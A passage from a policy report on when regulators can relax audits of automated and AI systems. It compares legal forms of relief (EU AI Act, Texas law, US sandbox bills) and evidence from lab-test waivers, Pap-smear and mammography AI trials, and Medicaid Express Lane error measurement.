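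The statement does not exempt banks from any examination. A bank must still meet its anti-money-laundering obligations, and examiners can still criticize its existing process on other evidence. The word "automatically" also limits the protection, so a bank whose pilot exposed thousands of reports it should have filed could not count on forgiveness. FinCEN did offer to consider exceptions to its own rules when banks ran tests, but a bank had to ask for one and keep its overall program effective.

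The statement is guidance, which the agencies can revise without new legislation. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 went further by requiring the Treasury to write standards for how financial institutions test such technology.

This is a modest form of relief, and a good one to start with when nobody knows how accurate a system is. The bank can run the old and new systems on the same transactions, and investigators can see what each catches that the other misses. This gives the regulator more evidence. But the promise helps only firms that fear what a test will reveal. It does nothing for a firm that finds the new system too expensive, since it must pay for both systems during the pilot and still undergo every examination.

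### Presumptions of compliance

A rebuttable presumption treats a party as compliant unless someone proves otherwise. Article 40 of the EU AI Act creates one for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The presumption applies when a system conforms to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the EU then lists in its Official Journal. It extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so conforming to a record-keeping standard creates no presumption that the system is accurate.

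For most of these uses, the Act already lets the provider assess its own system, so the presumption removes no outside check. For biometric systems, however, a provider that fully applies the relevant standards can do the assessment itself instead of going to an independent body. This relieves the provider of an outside audit, but that audit is of the system rather than its outputs.

Authorities can still demand technical documentation and investigate a system they suspect, and providers must report serious incidents. But a presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof to the regulator. If it thinks that a system built to the standard makes too many errors, it has to show this, and for that it needs a sample of outputs. The presumption and an end to random checks are each defensible alone, but they combine badly because the regulator would have to prove an error rate it has stopped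 measuring.

A presumption also cannot work until a standard exists, so the regulator's timetable depends partly on the technical committee that writes it. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk requirements.

Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a company escapes liability for a violation if it discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as NIST's generative AI profile. People sometimes describe this provision as a safe harbor for any company that follows such a framework, but the company must also have discovered the violation itself.

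The provision also does not remove any audits, because the Act does not establish routine audits. The state attorney general investigates after complaints, can demand information about a system's data, outputs and performance, and must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing.

The Texas defense also has little to do with accuracy. The Act prohibits intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact does not by itself prove intent, as Stapleton and Bomberger (2026) point out in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services*. A lender whose system mistakenly rejects 5% of good applicants, with no intent to discriminate, would probably not be violating the Act, so it would not need the defense. A regulator that wants fewer wrong outputs would need to base any protection on measured errors, because a company can follow a risk management process carefully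 and still run an inaccurate system.

### Sandbox waivers

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited program in which a regulator relaxes certain rules for approved participants and observes the results. Utah, for example, has used one for AI prescription renewals. Sandboxes differ greatly in the relief they offer and what they require in return.

A regulatory sandbox under Article 57 of the EU AI Act mainly puts a company under closer supervision than its competitors. The company develops and tests a system for a limited period before putting it on the market, following a plan agreed with the authority. Officials give guidance and can suspend the testing if they find a serious risk that cannot be mitigated. If the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities impose no administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but the company remains liable for damage to others.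 At the end it gets an exit report, which other authorities must take into account when they assess the system. The Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by August 2026.

American bills on AI in finance would go much further. A bipartisan group introduced H.R. 4801, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, in July 2025. The House Financial Services Committee passed an amended version on 24 June 2026, and a companion measure appeared in July as section 10509 of the Senate's bill on digital asset markets. Neither was law when Woodall criticized them that August in *Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026).

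Under the bills, a bank or other regulated firm applies to its regulator to run an "AI test project". The firm names the regulations it wants waived or modified and proposes an "alternative compliance strategy". The regulator must approve the application if the application is more likely than not to meet the bill's requirements. Once it approves, the regulator can enforce the waived rules only through the firm's strategy, though it keeps its powers against fraud, market manipulation and unsound banking.

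The bills' stated purpose is to let firms experiment without "unnecessary or unduly burdensome" rules or the expectation of enforcement. There is some evidence that legal uncertainty holds firms back. According to Stapleton and Bomberger, industry representatives told the US Government Accountability Office that they had been more cautious about AI where they were unsure how regulations would apply. But a firm that doesn't know what a rule requires could get clear guidance or a no-action letter rather than an exemption. Woodall adds that financial firms already use AI for credit scoring, customer service and trading under existing law.

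Woodall, whose brief appears on the website of an advocacy coalition, objects most strongly to the firm's power to choose its own oversight. The bills set no limit on what a strategy can waive. A firm could propose a strategy with no supervision, and it would also propose the project's size, growth and end date. The minimum term is one year, and there is no maximum. The bills do not require continued testing of whether the system still works as intended, and a firm would not have to tell customers they were part of a test.

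The approval standard is just as important. Suppose an agency receives ten applications and judges that each has a 60% chance of meeting the requirements. It has to approve all ten, and on average four will fall short. That might be acceptable if the agency could stop those four quickly, but it would have to seek a court order and show, for instance, an "immediate danger to consumers or investors". The House version also mentions cease-and-desist orders, but only for projects causing harm that is irreparable or impossible to mitigate. A system that wrongly refuses 3% of loan applicants might never meet either test.

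Woodall probably goes too far in treating the safeguards as worthless. An approval can include "any other limitations or conditions", and a determined agency might use those words to require a random sample of decisions every month. Woodall replies that the current heads of the financial agencies are too close to industry to do so. Whether the bills are dangerous therefore depends heavily on who runs the agencies. It would depend less on who runs them if the statute required sampling and an end date.

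### Matching the form to the evidence

A regulator can also use these forms in sequence. If it has no reliable figures on a system, it can begin by tolerating failed pilots while continuing all its audits. If the pilot goes well, it can lengthen the interval between inspections for operators with good results and keep sampling outputs. A presumption of compliance makes more sense later, once there is a standard that predicts accuracy. A regulator that starts with a broad waiver gives up its usual sources of evidence when it most needs them.

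| Legal form | Check that disappears | Who must prove what | What the regulator still receives | How the relief ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inspection and longer intervals (Japan) | The governor's yearly inspection and inspections after alterations | The plant proves that it meets the certification requirements | Notices of larger alterations, and stored records when officials visit | Expiry after five or seven years, or revocation |
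| No-action letter (Upstart) | None clearly; the main benefit is a lower risk of penalty | The company makes the case for one described model | Test results and advance notice of model changes | Expiry after three years, or early termination |
| Tolerance of failed pilots (US banks) | None | Examiners need more than a failed pilot to criticize a bank | Everything it received before | The agencies revise the statement |
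| Presumption of compliance (EU, Article 40) | Independent assessment of some biometric systems | The provider shows that it met the standard; the authority must then prove a breach | Documentation on request and reports of serious incidents | The authority rebuts the presumption, or the EU withdraws the standard |
| Risk-framework defense (Texas) | None | The company shows that it found the violation itself and followed a framework | Information that the attorney general demands after a complaint | The company stops meeting the conditions |
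| Supervised sandbox (EU, Article 57) | None; supervision increases | The company follows the agreed plan in good faith | Close observation and an exit report | The agreed period ends, or officials suspend the test |
| Sandbox waiver (US finance bills) | Whatever the approved strategy removes | The firm shows that it more likely than not meets the requirements | Whatever the approved strategy provides | The project's end date, or usually a court order |

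## Setting the accuracy test a system must pass first

Before a regulator reduces checks on a system, it can require the system to pass an accuracy test. Medicine has unusually long experience of this. Since 1992, American clinics have been able to run simple laboratory tests without routine inspection, and since 1998 American laboratories have been able to use image analysis to report some cervical smears as normal without anyone looking at them. Researchers are now asking whether similar exemptions could work for AI that reads mammograms and chest X-rays.

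A developer's accuracy figure often comes from trained staff using the system on a mixed set of cases. Before exempting a system from routine audits, the regulator needs to know how accurate it is when ordinary users run it on the cases that will go unchecked, and how that compares with the accuracy of the people who check those cases now.

Suppose 10,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have a disease. An AI system clears 4,000 scans as normal, 5 of them wrongly. Its developer can truthfully say that the system catches 95% of the sick patients and that 99.9% of its clearances are correct. But the regulator can't work out from these figures how many more patients would be missed if no human read those 4,000 scans. If human readers would have caught 4 of the 5, the exemption adds 4 missed patients, or one for every 1,000 readings avoided. If they would have caught only 1, it adds one for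 every 4,000.

### Laboratory tests without inspectors

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) cover almost all testing of human specimens in the United States, but sites that perform only "waived" tests are exempt from routine inspection. According to *Enrollment and Certification Processes in the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments Program* (2001), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, a test legally qualifies as waived if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for home use or if it has an insignificant risk of a wrong result. The risk can be insignificant because the test is "so simple and accurate as to render the likelihood of erroneous results negligible", or because a mistake in performing it poses no reasonable risk of harm to the patient.

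A waived site has to enroll, pay a fee every two years and follow the manufacturer's instructions. Its staff need no qualifications, and it doesn't have to take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends samples with known answers. Inspectors can still visit after a complaint.

The home-use route is probably the weakest part of this entry test, because the harm from an error depends on what people do with the result. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, gives an example in *Initiating On-Site Visits To Facilities Enrolled In the CLIA Program* (2002). A glucose meter that FDA has approved for home use automatically counts as waived everywhere, so a nursing home can use it to decide a patient's next dose of insulin. If the staff haven't learned to use the meter properly, the patient could get a dangerous dose.

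The exemption grew far beyond its original size. Scott reports in *The Labs No One Inspects* that 67,294 sites performed only waived tests in 1993. By 2019 there were 186,746, or 71% of all testing sites, and the number of waived tests had risen from 8 to more than 130. In 2005, these sites made up 58% of all testing sites but performed under 10% of the country's tests.

### What the visits to waived sites measured

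In 1999, inspectors in Colorado and Ohio got permission to visit a random sample of sites that nobody routinely inspected, about 100 in each state. They found 56% of the Colorado sites and 45% of the Ohio sites out of compliance. Some sites lacked the manufacturer's instructions, some had them but didn't follow them, and some were performing tests that their certificates did not allow. The sites knew the inspectors were coming, so everyday practice may have been worse.

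CMS then extended the visits to eight more states, and in 2002 it began visiting about 2% of waived sites nationwide each year. *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites*, a 2005 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report by Howerton, Anderson and colleagues, analyzed the first three years of the national visits.

| Visits | Sites | How officials chose them | Main findings |
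|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado and Ohio, 1999 | About 200 | At random | 56% and 45% out of compliance |
| Eight more states | About 460 | On the model of the earlier visits | 32% lacked current instructions; 32% skipped required quality control; 16% did not follow current instructions |
| Nationwide, 2002–2004 | 4,214 | By surveyors, partly for convenience; sites could refuse | 12% lacked current instructions; 21% skipped required quality control |

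The lower figures in the last row don't prove that practice improved. Surveyors picked those sites themselves, whereas the earlier samples were more representative. The earlier samples also included laboratories that examine some specimens under a microscope, which is harder to do well.

Colorado's inspectors also checked waived tests in larger laboratories that get routine inspections. They found that 40% of these laboratories failed to follow the instructions for their waived tests, though they had expected few problems. Routine inspections covered only the more complex tests, so the waived ones went unchecked there too. Evidently, regular inspection of an organization does not guarantee good work on the outputs that inspectors skip.

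All of these figures describe bad practice. Howerton and colleagues state that the national visits did not assess how often waived sites gave wrong results or whether the lapses affected any results, so the regulator still had no error rate after more than 4,000 visits. They also report that nobody had systematically collected data on what happened to patients.

A rate of bad practice is a poor substitute for a measured error rate, because inspectors could report the same rate of bad practice whether few or many results were unreliable. Suppose 21% of sites skip quality control, and its only purpose is to catch the one batch of test kits in 200 that is faulty. Then about 0.1% of all batches would have a fault that goes unnoticed. But if 21% of sites store their kits somewhere hot enough to ruin them, up to a fifth of all results could be unreliable.

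CMS had only anecdotes to offer its staff in case they were asked whether wrong results had hurt anyone. An Alabama mother with laboratory training took her diabetic son to a doctor's office, where a waived meter gave a normal glucose reading despite his symptoms. She doubted the result and took him to an emergency room, which found high blood sugar. Some sites were cutting the cards that detect blood in stool into halves or thirds to save money. Cutting a card spoils the distribution of its chemicals and could hide a sign of bowel cancer. The cards may well have been accurate when used whole. An entry test should therefore include the kind of staff who will do the work, under the usual pressure of time and money.

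The CDC report found many reasons to expect problems with ordinary users. In the year before the visit, 43% of sites had a change in testing staff. In a separate study of sites in the Pacific Northwest, 17% of staff had trained themselves from the kit's instructions.

CMS could have measured errors fairly cheaply by sending samples with known answers to a random group of sites. Instead, it stopped its visits to 2% of sites in 2016. Scott reports that the most recent studies of waived testing were then about 15 years old.

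### Filing Pap smears unread

A Pap smear is a slide of cells from the cervix, which a technician searches under a microscope for cancer or the changes that come before it. Most slides are normal, and technicians can easily overlook a few abnormal cells among thousands. American laboratories therefore have to re-examine a random 10% of the slides that technicians pass.

NeoPath's AutoPap scans Pap smear slides and scores how likely each one is to be abnormal. FDA first approved it in September 1995 for rechecking slides that technicians had already passed, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. NeoPath then asked FDA to approve it for screening slides before technicians did. As Medtech Insight's *In Brief* reports, FDA's advisory panel rejected this in September 1996, and the company returned with data from a new trial. The panel then voted 8–0 for approval with conditions,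 according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*.

FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. The approval statement, reproduced in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, let a laboratory file up to 25% of successfully processed slides with no human review. In return, AutoPap had to select at least 15% of slides for a second manual review. The approval excluded slides the laboratory considered high-risk.

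The trial behind the approval was well designed for this decision. *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) describes how laboratories screened the same slides twice, first the usual way and then with AutoPap. In the usual process, technicians screened every slide and rechecked a random 10%. In the AutoPap process, the system set aside the lowest-scoring quarter as normal, technicians screened the rest, and the highest-scoring slides were rechecked. Where the two results disagreed, a further review decided which was right. The AutoPap process was better at identifying abnormal slides. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the trial included more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, while Medtech Insight gives about 31,500.

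The comparison included the existing 10% recheck, so it tested the new process against everything it would replace. But if both processes classified an abnormal slide as normal, nobody looked at it again, so the trial could show which process was better but not how many abnormal slides both had missed.

The overall result also combined a loss with a gain. Leaving a quarter of the slides unread can only reduce the number of cases found, while a better-targeted recheck finds extra cases elsewhere. If the unread slides contain 5 cases that technicians would have caught and the recheck finds 15 extra, the laboratory gains 10 cases overall. If it later drops the recheck to save money but still files slides unread, it loses 5. A regulator that grants relief based on such a trial should make the compensating check a condition, as FDA did.

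### Later studies of AutoPap

Confortini, Bonardi and colleagues (2003), in *A feasibility study of the use of the AutoPap screening system*, ran 14,145 smears from Florence's screening program through AutoPap, which marked 16.9% as needing no review. Among 32 women who turned out to have high-grade precancer, conventional reading detected 31 and AutoPap 30. This is reassuring, but a difference of one case is weak evidence of which is safer.

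Vassilakos, Petignat and colleagues tested AutoPap in Geneva on 8,676 slides that people had already read (*Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, 2002). All 45 slides with high-grade changes or cancer were among the 46% that AutoPap scored highest. The lower-scoring group contained 55 slides with milder or uncertain abnormalities, about 16% of all abnormal slides. The study left out another 977 slides, 12 of them abnormal, that the machine had failed to process. In practice a person would read those, so leaving them out is fair as long as nobody counts them as work saved.

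*How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) describes laboratories at Kaiser in California and at Massachusetts General Hospital that were filing about a fifth of their slides unread. Kaiser's medical director said that an early study with the machine had found 53 additional high-grade cases in a year. Laboratories were also stretching the exemption. Many in Europe reportedly filed as many as 50% of slides unread, twice the American limit. Some American users put high-risk slides through the machine, which FDA's original approval for conventional smears did not cover. They argued that women at high risk deserved the more sensitive method. They may have been right about sensitivity, and at least one laboratory still had a person screen all of those slides.

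Large commercial laboratories could have settled many of these questions, since they read far more slides than any trial includes. David Wilbur, who headed cytopathology at Massachusetts General, did not expect them to publish their accuracy figures. If a laboratory announced that it had read 98% of its slides correctly, lawyers would ask which patients were in the other 2%. A regulator that wants such figures will probably have to require them before it grants relief.

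### The British trial of unread slides

The most informative test of unread filing came from Greater Manchester, where *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) randomized 72,837 screening samples. Staff read 48,271 of them both manually and with one of two automated systems. One of these systems, FocalPoint, was a successor to AutoPap. The worse of the manual and automated results determined the woman's care, so the trial could measure the machines' mistakes without exposing women to them.

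The trial tested two uses of automation. In guided reading, a person examines only the parts of the slide that the machine picks out. This was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for CIN2+ (moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer). In unread filing, FocalPoint marked 22% of its slides as needing no review, and these contained 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases among the slides it had ranked. The researchers recommended against guided reading but judged the "no further review" mark very reliable.

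Unread filing, which involved no human, did better partly because it covered only the slides that the machine found easiest, whereas guided reading also had to deal with the difficult ones. Readers' errors also contributed. Reviewers re-examined 61 diseased slides that manual reading had caught and guided reading had missed. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the reader, who had looked at them and misjudged them. Cells near the edge of the view were easy to overlook, and a reader who sees only selected areas loses the context of the whole slide. The machine was thus much better at locating abnormal cells than the machine and reader together were at reporting them.

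A device can be more accurate when tested alone than it is in use. A developer that tested only whether the device pointed at the right cells would have counted about three-quarters of these misses as successes.

In the trial, FocalPoint marked 4,569 slides for filing, and 10 of them came from women with CIN2+, including one with an early cancer. Filing these slides unread would miss one case for every 457 readings avoided. But 3,740 of the slides came from routine screening rather than from women with earlier abnormal results or similar concerns, and only 2 of the 10 cases were among them. Exempting only the routine slides from reading would still avoid more than 80% of those readings and would miss one case for every 1,870 avoided. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the restriction looks well worthwhile.

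British laboratories gave slides a "rapid review", a quick second look, and Kitchener and colleagues suggested that some form of it could continue for quality control. But in the trial, rapid review would not have caught the four most serious cases among the unread slides. A regulator that keeps a quick check as a safeguard should test whether it catches serious errors.

The figures also omit any disease that both readings missed, because women whose slides looked normal on both had no further examination. This omission matters a great deal for estimating the true rate of undetected errors, but less for deciding whether to grant relief, because manual reading would have missed those cases anyway.

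The researchers estimated that reading the slides manually would be the better buy only if the health service were willing to pay at least about £2,500 for each additional CIN2+ case detected. The NHS screening program approved unread filing in 2011, according to a supplier's announcement in LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011). England has since switched to testing first for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, and laboratories now read slides only from women who test positive. These women are much more likely to have disease than those in the trial, so the old result would not justify filing their slides unread.

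### Why later cervical systems kept a reader

Later machines mostly guided a human reader. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) describes systems that scan a slide and direct the technician to the fields most likely to be abnormal. The ThinPrep Imaging System, for example, selects 22 fields. FDA's document on the system describes a trial meant to show that reviewing slides this way was equivalent to manual review.

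This is probably partly because guided reading saves more work than unread filing does. Filing removes at most a quarter of the slides. Guided reading covers every slide the machine can process, and reduces the area a technician has to examine on a normal slide by about 70%. In the Manchester trial, it let people read 60% to 80% more slides a day. A laboratory could therefore save a lot of labor without having to defend a result that no person had seen.

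Modern AI has not changed this arrangement. In January 2024, FDA authorized Hologic's Genius system, which uses a neural network. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, the AI selects cells and displays them in a gallery. A qualified person must review the whole gallery and make the diagnosis, returning to the glass slide if in doubt. In a study of 1,994 slides at four sites, readers identified 81.5% of slides with high-grade changes or worse when using the AI, compared with 74.0% when reading manually. They also wrongly flagged slightly more normal slides when using the AI.

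ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports that AI assistance raised readers' sensitivity from 71.3% to 85.7% in a randomized crossover trial at four Chinese centers. The four readers were not experts, so experts might gain less.

These large improvements are good reasons to use the AI, but they are weak grounds for removing the human reader, because they were measured with a person and an AI working together. They don't show how many abnormal slides the AI would miss alone, or how many of its mistakes the person corrected.

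### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The second reading is a routine check on the first, so dropping it for some women relaxes an audit, though one radiologist still reads each mammogram.

The strongest evidence on this comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized more than 105,000 women. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the rest. Radiologists in this group did 44% fewer readings than those in the group with ordinary double reading, and found 338 cancers compared with 262.

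Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore report interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that AI increased the rate of interval cancers by more than about 18%.

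Interval cancers are an excellent outcome to measure in an entry test. Doctors usually find them because the woman has symptoms, so the count doesn't depend on the opinion of the AI or of the radiologist it replaced. The drawback is the wait for results, which was about two years in Sweden.

Germany's PRAIM study, published in January 2025, was larger, with 463,094 women, but it tested AI as an aid to both radiologists, who could choose whether to use it. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. This shows AI can help two readers in everyday practice, although the women were not randomized and the first results did not include interval cancers.

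ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Stockholm study, came closer to testing AI without a first reader. Two radiologists and an AI system all read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Following only the AI's flags would have found 246 cancers, compared with 250 from following the two radiologists' flags. However, radiologists still discussed every flagged case and decided which women to recall. The study suggests that AI can choose which mammograms radiologists should discuss, but it included no women whose mammograms only the AI had read.

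A regulator could reasonably use MASAI to justify removing the second reader from lower-risk mammograms. Removing both readers would need a separate trial, because in MASAI the remaining radiologist may have caught cancers that the software scored as low-risk.

### Chest X-rays with no reader

Some companies already sell AI that reports normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. In Denmark, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested one such tool on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. Chest radiologists judged 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal. The AI flagged 1,090 of the abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%.

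But the exemption would apply only to the images that the AI cleared. Of the 130 it cleared, 10 were abnormal, so one in 13 of the unread reports would have been wrong. The rate was this high mainly because most of these hospital patients had something abnormal on their X-ray. In a clinic where nearly everyone is healthy, far fewer of the images cleared by the same tool would be abnormal. An entry test therefore has to include the same mix of patients as the place where the system will be used.

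The AI did well, however, compared with the check it would replace. The original hospital reports identified only 72% of the abnormal images. The gap was smaller for critical findings, where the AI flagged 99.8% and the reports 93.5%. A regulator that insisted on no errors would reject a tool that missed fewer abnormal images than the radiologists did.

The study tested the tool on old images, and the researchers did not follow the patients to see who later turned out to have cancer. The benefit was also modest, since the tool correctly cleared only 8% of all the images. A sensible first step would be to run the tool in the background while radiologists read every image as usual, and to check later diagnoses among the patients it would have cleared.

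### Choosing the size of the test and the pass mark

The size of an entry test depends on the number of bad cases in it, which may be a tiny part of the total. If a system misses a share p of bad cases, the chance that it misses none out of n is

(1 − p)^n

If a system misses a fraction p of bad cases, the chance that it misses none in a sample of n falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the regulator needs to test the system on about 300 bad cases without a miss. In Geneva, all 45 high-grade slides scored high, which is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. About one slide in 193 there was high-grade, so collecting 300 would take roughly 58,000 slides.

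The regulator can reduce this number by adding known bad cases from the archives. It should then use those cases only to estimate how many bad cases the system misses, and run a separate set of ordinary cases to see how many it clears and how common bad cases are. The archive contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Cases discovered through later harm are especially valuable because the old check missed them.

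Agreement with human reviewers is a poor pass mark on its own. Developers can measure it quickly, and it featured in the evidence before Utah launched its AI prescription renewals, but it counts a mistake the system shares with the reviewers as a success and a correction of their mistake as a failure. It also treats all disagreements alike. Two systems could each agree with doctors on 98% of cases even if, in the remaining 2%, one was overcautious and the other approved something dangerous. An independent panel that doesn't know which answer came from the machine can settle the disagreements, and should also review a random sample of the agreements.

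The regulator also has to decide how much worse than the present check a system may perform. MASAI set its limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers, which at the control group's rate would have allowed about 35 more per 100,000 women screened. The AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group, but a system could pass such a test while doing slightly worse. Whoever approves the limit should see it as a number of people, next to the number of readings the system would save.

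## Continuing to measure errors after audits stop

A system that passes an entry test can get worse afterward, so someone has to keep measuring errors among the exempt outputs. The US Congress removed one group of public health insurance decisions from the ordinary error checks and ordered a separate check instead, but nobody carried it out. Italy has exempted some tax deductions from document checks without providing for a sample of them to be checked. Both cases involve matching government records, not AI.

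### Enrolling children on another agency's findings

Medicaid insures Americans with low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children whose families earn slightly too much for Medicaid. *CHIPRA Mandated Evaluation of Express Lane Eligibility* (Hoag, Swinburn and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that 4.4 million children were eligible for public coverage in 2010 but not enrolled. Many of their parents had presumably already proved their low income to another office, such as the one that runs food stamps.

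Section 203 of the *Children's Health Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2009* (U.S. Congress, 2009) lets a state rely on another office's finding, even if that office counts income or household members differently. Under this policy, called Express Lane Eligibility, the state does not have to collect or verify the information again. Congress also made Express Lane one of eight policies that could help a state qualify for bonus payments.

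In *Review of Secretary's Report on Express Lane Eligibility*, Forbes (2014) told the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid how states' use of the option differed. New Jersey and Maryland used tax records to find children who might be eligible and mailed their families partly completed forms. Louisiana used findings from the food stamp program to automate enrollment and renewal.

The relief has sensible limits. The state must still verify citizenship, and it cannot use findings from a for-profit company. It can enroll a child based on another agency's finding, but a child who fails on that finding must go through the regular procedure. The main risk is therefore that states enroll children who don't qualify.

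### The separate error rate

States ordinarily measured eligibility errors through Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) and Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control. Section 203 required states to exclude Express Lane children from both, and the regulation *Medicaid Program and Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP)* (Federal Register, 2010) included the exclusion from PERM.

There was a reasonable case for treating these children separately. A state can set an Express Lane income limit that exceeds its usual Medicaid limit by at least 30 percentage points of the federal poverty level. Any child below the higher limit counts as meeting the income test. A reviewer who applied the usual limit would record some lawful enrollments as errors.

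In place of the ordinary measurement, each state had to tag the children it enrolled this way. Every year it had to do a full eligibility review of a statistically valid, federally approved sample of them. It then had to report the error rate, measured as the share of money wrongly spent, not the share of children wrongly enrolled. A state with a rate above 3% in either of its first two years had to show what it was doing to reduce errors.

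A state with an error rate above 3% would also lose federal money, but only for errors in the sample. Suppose a state has 200,000 Express Lane children who cost $2,000 each, and it reviews 200 of them. If 10% of the $400,000 spent on the sample is wrong, the state loses the 7% above the threshold, or $28,000. If the penalty covered all 200,000 children, the state would lose $28 million.

Such a small penalty makes it safer for a state to measure honestly. States had already fought larger penalties. In 1992 they defeated penalties based on the older quality control program because a federal appeals board found its samples too inaccurate, according to *Medicaid/CHIP Program; Medicaid Program and Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP)* (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2017). But a loss of $28,000 also gives a state little reason to fix anything. Publicity might have given states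 a reason, but section 203 didn't require them to publish their rates, only to submit them to the federal health department.

### Why the rates never appeared

*Medicaid Enrollment Using the Express Lane Eligibility Option* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2016) reported that the states did not produce the required error rates. CMS, the federal agency in charge, had said in February 2010 that it would specify the method in a regulation, but it still had not done so when the auditors asked. CMS explained that Express Lane was originally due to expire in September 2013 and was about to end while the agency was considering guidance.

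Congress then extended the option, eventually to September 2017. The expiry date gave the agency a reason to put off collecting evidence, although such dates are supposed to make legislators look at the evidence before they renew something. In 2014, while the commission was considering whether Express Lane should become permanent, Forbes told it that nobody had any information on the program's error rate. By the states' unaudited figures, Medicaid enrollment through Express Lane had grown from 72,435 people in 2010 to 607,481 in 2013.

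Congress had also set aside $5 million for an independent evaluation, which was supposed to include its own sample of wrongly enrolled children. The evaluators left the sample out because CMS had no document settling how states should report error rates. The lack of that document had also stopped the yearly measurement.

Even with a method, many states would have struggled to draw the sample. CMS assigned no standard codes and told states it expected them to be able to identify their Express Lane enrollees. Six Medicaid programs had difficulty doing so, and Maryland could not. Some states broke the rules by leaving these children in their ordinary PERM samples, sometimes because they couldn't tell which ones to remove. This kept some check on Express Lane decisions but did not produce a separate error rate for them.

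### What the inspector general found

The first real measurement came in October 2016, more than seven years after the act, and only because Congress had ordered it. The auditors examined 157 people from ten states who had Medicaid coverage at some point in 2014. The states had correctly determined eligibility for 133. The table shows what happened with the other 24. Its rows add up to 25 because one person in Massachusetts had problems with both income and citizenship.

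| Finding | People | Where |
|---|---|---|
| No documents to support the income figure | 7 | Massachusetts |
| Income miscalculated, and in fact above the limit | 1 | Alabama |
| Citizenship not properly verified or documented | 8 | Massachusetts (7), South Dakota (1) |
| Data came from an agency the state had no approval to use | 2 | Colorado |
| Not enrolled through Express Lane at all | 7 | Alabama (3), Colorado, Louisiana, New Jersey, South Carolina |

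The auditors did not count the last seven people as errors. They called the other 17 "potentially ineligible" because some might have qualified if the state had followed the rules. From these 17, they estimated that 86,672 people, or 10.6% of Express Lane enrollees, were potentially ineligible, with a 90% confidence interval of 5.4% to 15.8%. Payments for them came to $284.1 million, compared with $1,461.5 million for eligible people. That is about 16% of the combined total, more than five times the 3% limit.

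The individual cases were less serious than these figures suggest. Only the Alabama file showed someone with too much income, and even that person might have qualified under another category. In most of the others, the evidence was missing or inadequate. Colorado, for instance, had approval to use school lunch data but used food stamp data instead, which broke the rules but doesn't show that the children's families earned too much.

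The estimate also depends heavily on a few cases. The auditors sampled a much smaller share of some groups than of others, so the Alabama case alone represents about 21,300 people, a quarter of the total. If it were the only error counted, the estimate would be 2.6% of enrollees instead of 10.6%. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but the gap shows why a regulator has to decide what counts as an error before counting errors.

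Automation does not seem to have caused most of the problems. Thirteen of the 17 people were in Massachusetts, where an office had redesigned its computer system and could no longer produce the income documents, and where agencies had accepted people's word that they were citizens. In Louisiana, which had automated the most, the auditors sampled 35 people and found no eligibility errors, though one of the 35 had not come through Express Lane. That result is encouraging, but 35 people are far too few to prove that the process was accurate. The audit could not give separate rates for each state, as the yearly samples would have.

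A companion report issued the same month, *Children's Health Insurance Program Enrollment Using the Express Lane Eligibility Option* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2016), found that of 120 children, 110 were correctly enrolled in CHIP, seven were potentially ineligible, and three had not come through Express Lane. The auditors estimated payments of $10.6 million for potentially ineligible children and $196.9 million for eligible ones, so about 5% of the money was in doubt. Three of the seven potentially ineligible children were from Pennsylvania families that earned too little for CHIP. Officials had left them in CHIP to avoid "bouncing" them between programs. These children may have qualified for Medicaid, so keeping them in CHIP was a different kind of error from insuring a child who qualifies for neither program.

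Neither audit included people whom caseworkers had enrolled in the usual way. There was also no ordinary error rate for 2014 to compare with, because CMS had replaced the eligibility parts of both measurement programs with pilot projects starting that fiscal year. The audits therefore cannot establish whether Express Lane made more mistakes than the process it replaced.

### Setting the errors against the enrollment

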